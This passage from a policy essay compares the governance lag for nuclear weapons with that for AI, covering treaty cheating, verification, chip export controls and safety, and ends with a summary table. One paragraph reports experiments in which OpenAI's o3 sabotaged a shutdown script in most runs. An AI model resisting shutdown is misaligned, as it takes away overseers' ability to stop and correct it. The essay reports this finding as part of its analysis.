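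Dodge and Hochberg's political objection to a treaty is that China would cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would shield Chinese companies from it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also argue that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme spread equipment and expertise that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

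If they are right about China, the third condition for a comparison still holds, but there is no prospect of a treaty and the agreement lag for AI never ends. They also dispute the argument's overall conclusion, because they believe faster American progress would make the United States safer.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no routine inspections, but kept to the Partial Test Ban, which other countries could monitor from outside. Cheating seems to depend on the chance of detection as well as on the character of the government. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and describes those agreements as especially fragile. This evidence supports improving verification more than it supports abandoning agreements.

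An AI treaty would not have to cover every use either. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) agree that banning all military AI is unworkable, but think states could prohibit some applications if they defined them clearly and could check compliance. Daley's agreement on training runs would not require inspectors to judge whether a particular email was fraudulent.

The alternative that Dodge and Hochberg propose has a similar enforcement problem. They report that Singapore charged three men in a case involving servers with restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. Keeping chips out of China would require much of the same knowledge about where they are as a treaty would, but without any Chinese help. By the estimates they cite, the advantage from controlling these supplies might have a half-life of five to ten years, so a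 country would need a plan for when that advantage fades.

In the comments on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer argues that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation even though they were further apart in ideology and trade than the United States and China are now. Zaidi and Dafoe made a similar observation in 2021. Closer ties should shorten the governance lag, but US-China relations have been poor in recent years, so this advantage may be small.

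Gibbons objects to the language of racing for a different reason. An American commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She thinks such comparisons misdirect policy, and that the US government needs more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Her criticism leaves the argument about lag largely intact, because it leads to much the same conclusion. A fuller history of the Manhattan Project would also give little support to racing, since Germany was not racing to build a bomb.

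### Systems that act, and systems that could help

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so the technology governments are trying to limit can speed up its own development, which nuclear weapons could not do. This affects premise 1, because growth may accelerate during the lag. The negotiators of 1963 could estimate how fast an arsenal would grow from the number of factories and the size of the budget, but people negotiating limits on AI would have to guess how much the next model would contribute to the one after it.

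AI systems can also act in ways their developers did not intend, and at least one has interfered with attempts to shut it down, which no nuclear weapon has done. Dodge and Hochberg describe experiments from May 2025 in which Palisade Research tested whether models would allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had. The situation was artificial, and newer models have since replaced o3.

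Safety is the second part of the analogy that Gibbons thinks people have neglected, and it is where nuclear weapons and AI differ most. After the crash at Goldsboro, engineers could identify a weak switch and fit a better one. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage because AI systems are complex and adapt to their surroundings. Two governments could also keep every promise to each other and still lose control of an AI system that one of them had built. The same lag in governance could therefore be more dangerous for AI.

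Rivals could still be brought together by a shared danger, because an uncontrollable AI system would threaten its owner as well as its owner's enemies, much as the spread of nuclear weapons threatened both superpowers. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former American official, who wants an AI equivalent of the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. Such technology could spread without a treaty, but it would help only if rivals recognised the danger in time, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI's accident risks are hard to discern.

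AI might also help with governance. The Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification among the less risky uses of AI in nuclear policy. Software could search satellite images for hidden data centres or compare thousands of chip records. But the people hiding those sites can use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes a similar contest between technologies that help countries build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them.

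AI would speed up drafting and analysis, but slowness in these tasks caused little of the nuclear delay. One participant at the Federation's roundtable pointed out that slow, human communication can calm a nuclear crisis by giving leaders time to hold back. AI could shorten the governance lag where governments already want an agreement but lack a way to verify it, though it would probably change little where they do not want one.

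### The differences and their likely effects

| Difference | Premise it affects | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies lead development | 3 and 5: causes of delay, resemblance | Shortens the lag for some domestic rules, but probably lengthens it overall |
| AI has many civilian uses | 3 and 5 | Lengthens the lag for broad limits, shortens it for particular uses, and makes nuclear institutions a poor model |
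| Companies release models often | 1 and 2: abrupt arrival, late governance | Shortens the proposal lag but blurs the starting date |
| No shared shock like Hiroshima | 2 and 3 | Lengthens the agreement lag, though a near miss might be enough to end it |
| Anyone can copy released software | 4: harm from delay | Makes a lag more costly, and chip controls only partly offset this |
| Strategic value may not level off | 3 and 5 | Lengthens the lag, and a lasting monopoly would make the treaties of 1968 and 1972 void as precedents |
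| Monitoring exposes more secrets as analysis improves | 3 | Lengthens the lag unless equipment can separate compliance from secrets |
| Rivals have closer ties than in 1946 | 3 | Shortens the lag slightly |
| AI systems act and help build successors | 1, 4 and 5 | Makes the same lag more dangerous, but may give rivals a shared interest in safety |
| AI can assist governance | 3 | Shortens the lag where rivals already want limits, but also helps them cheat |
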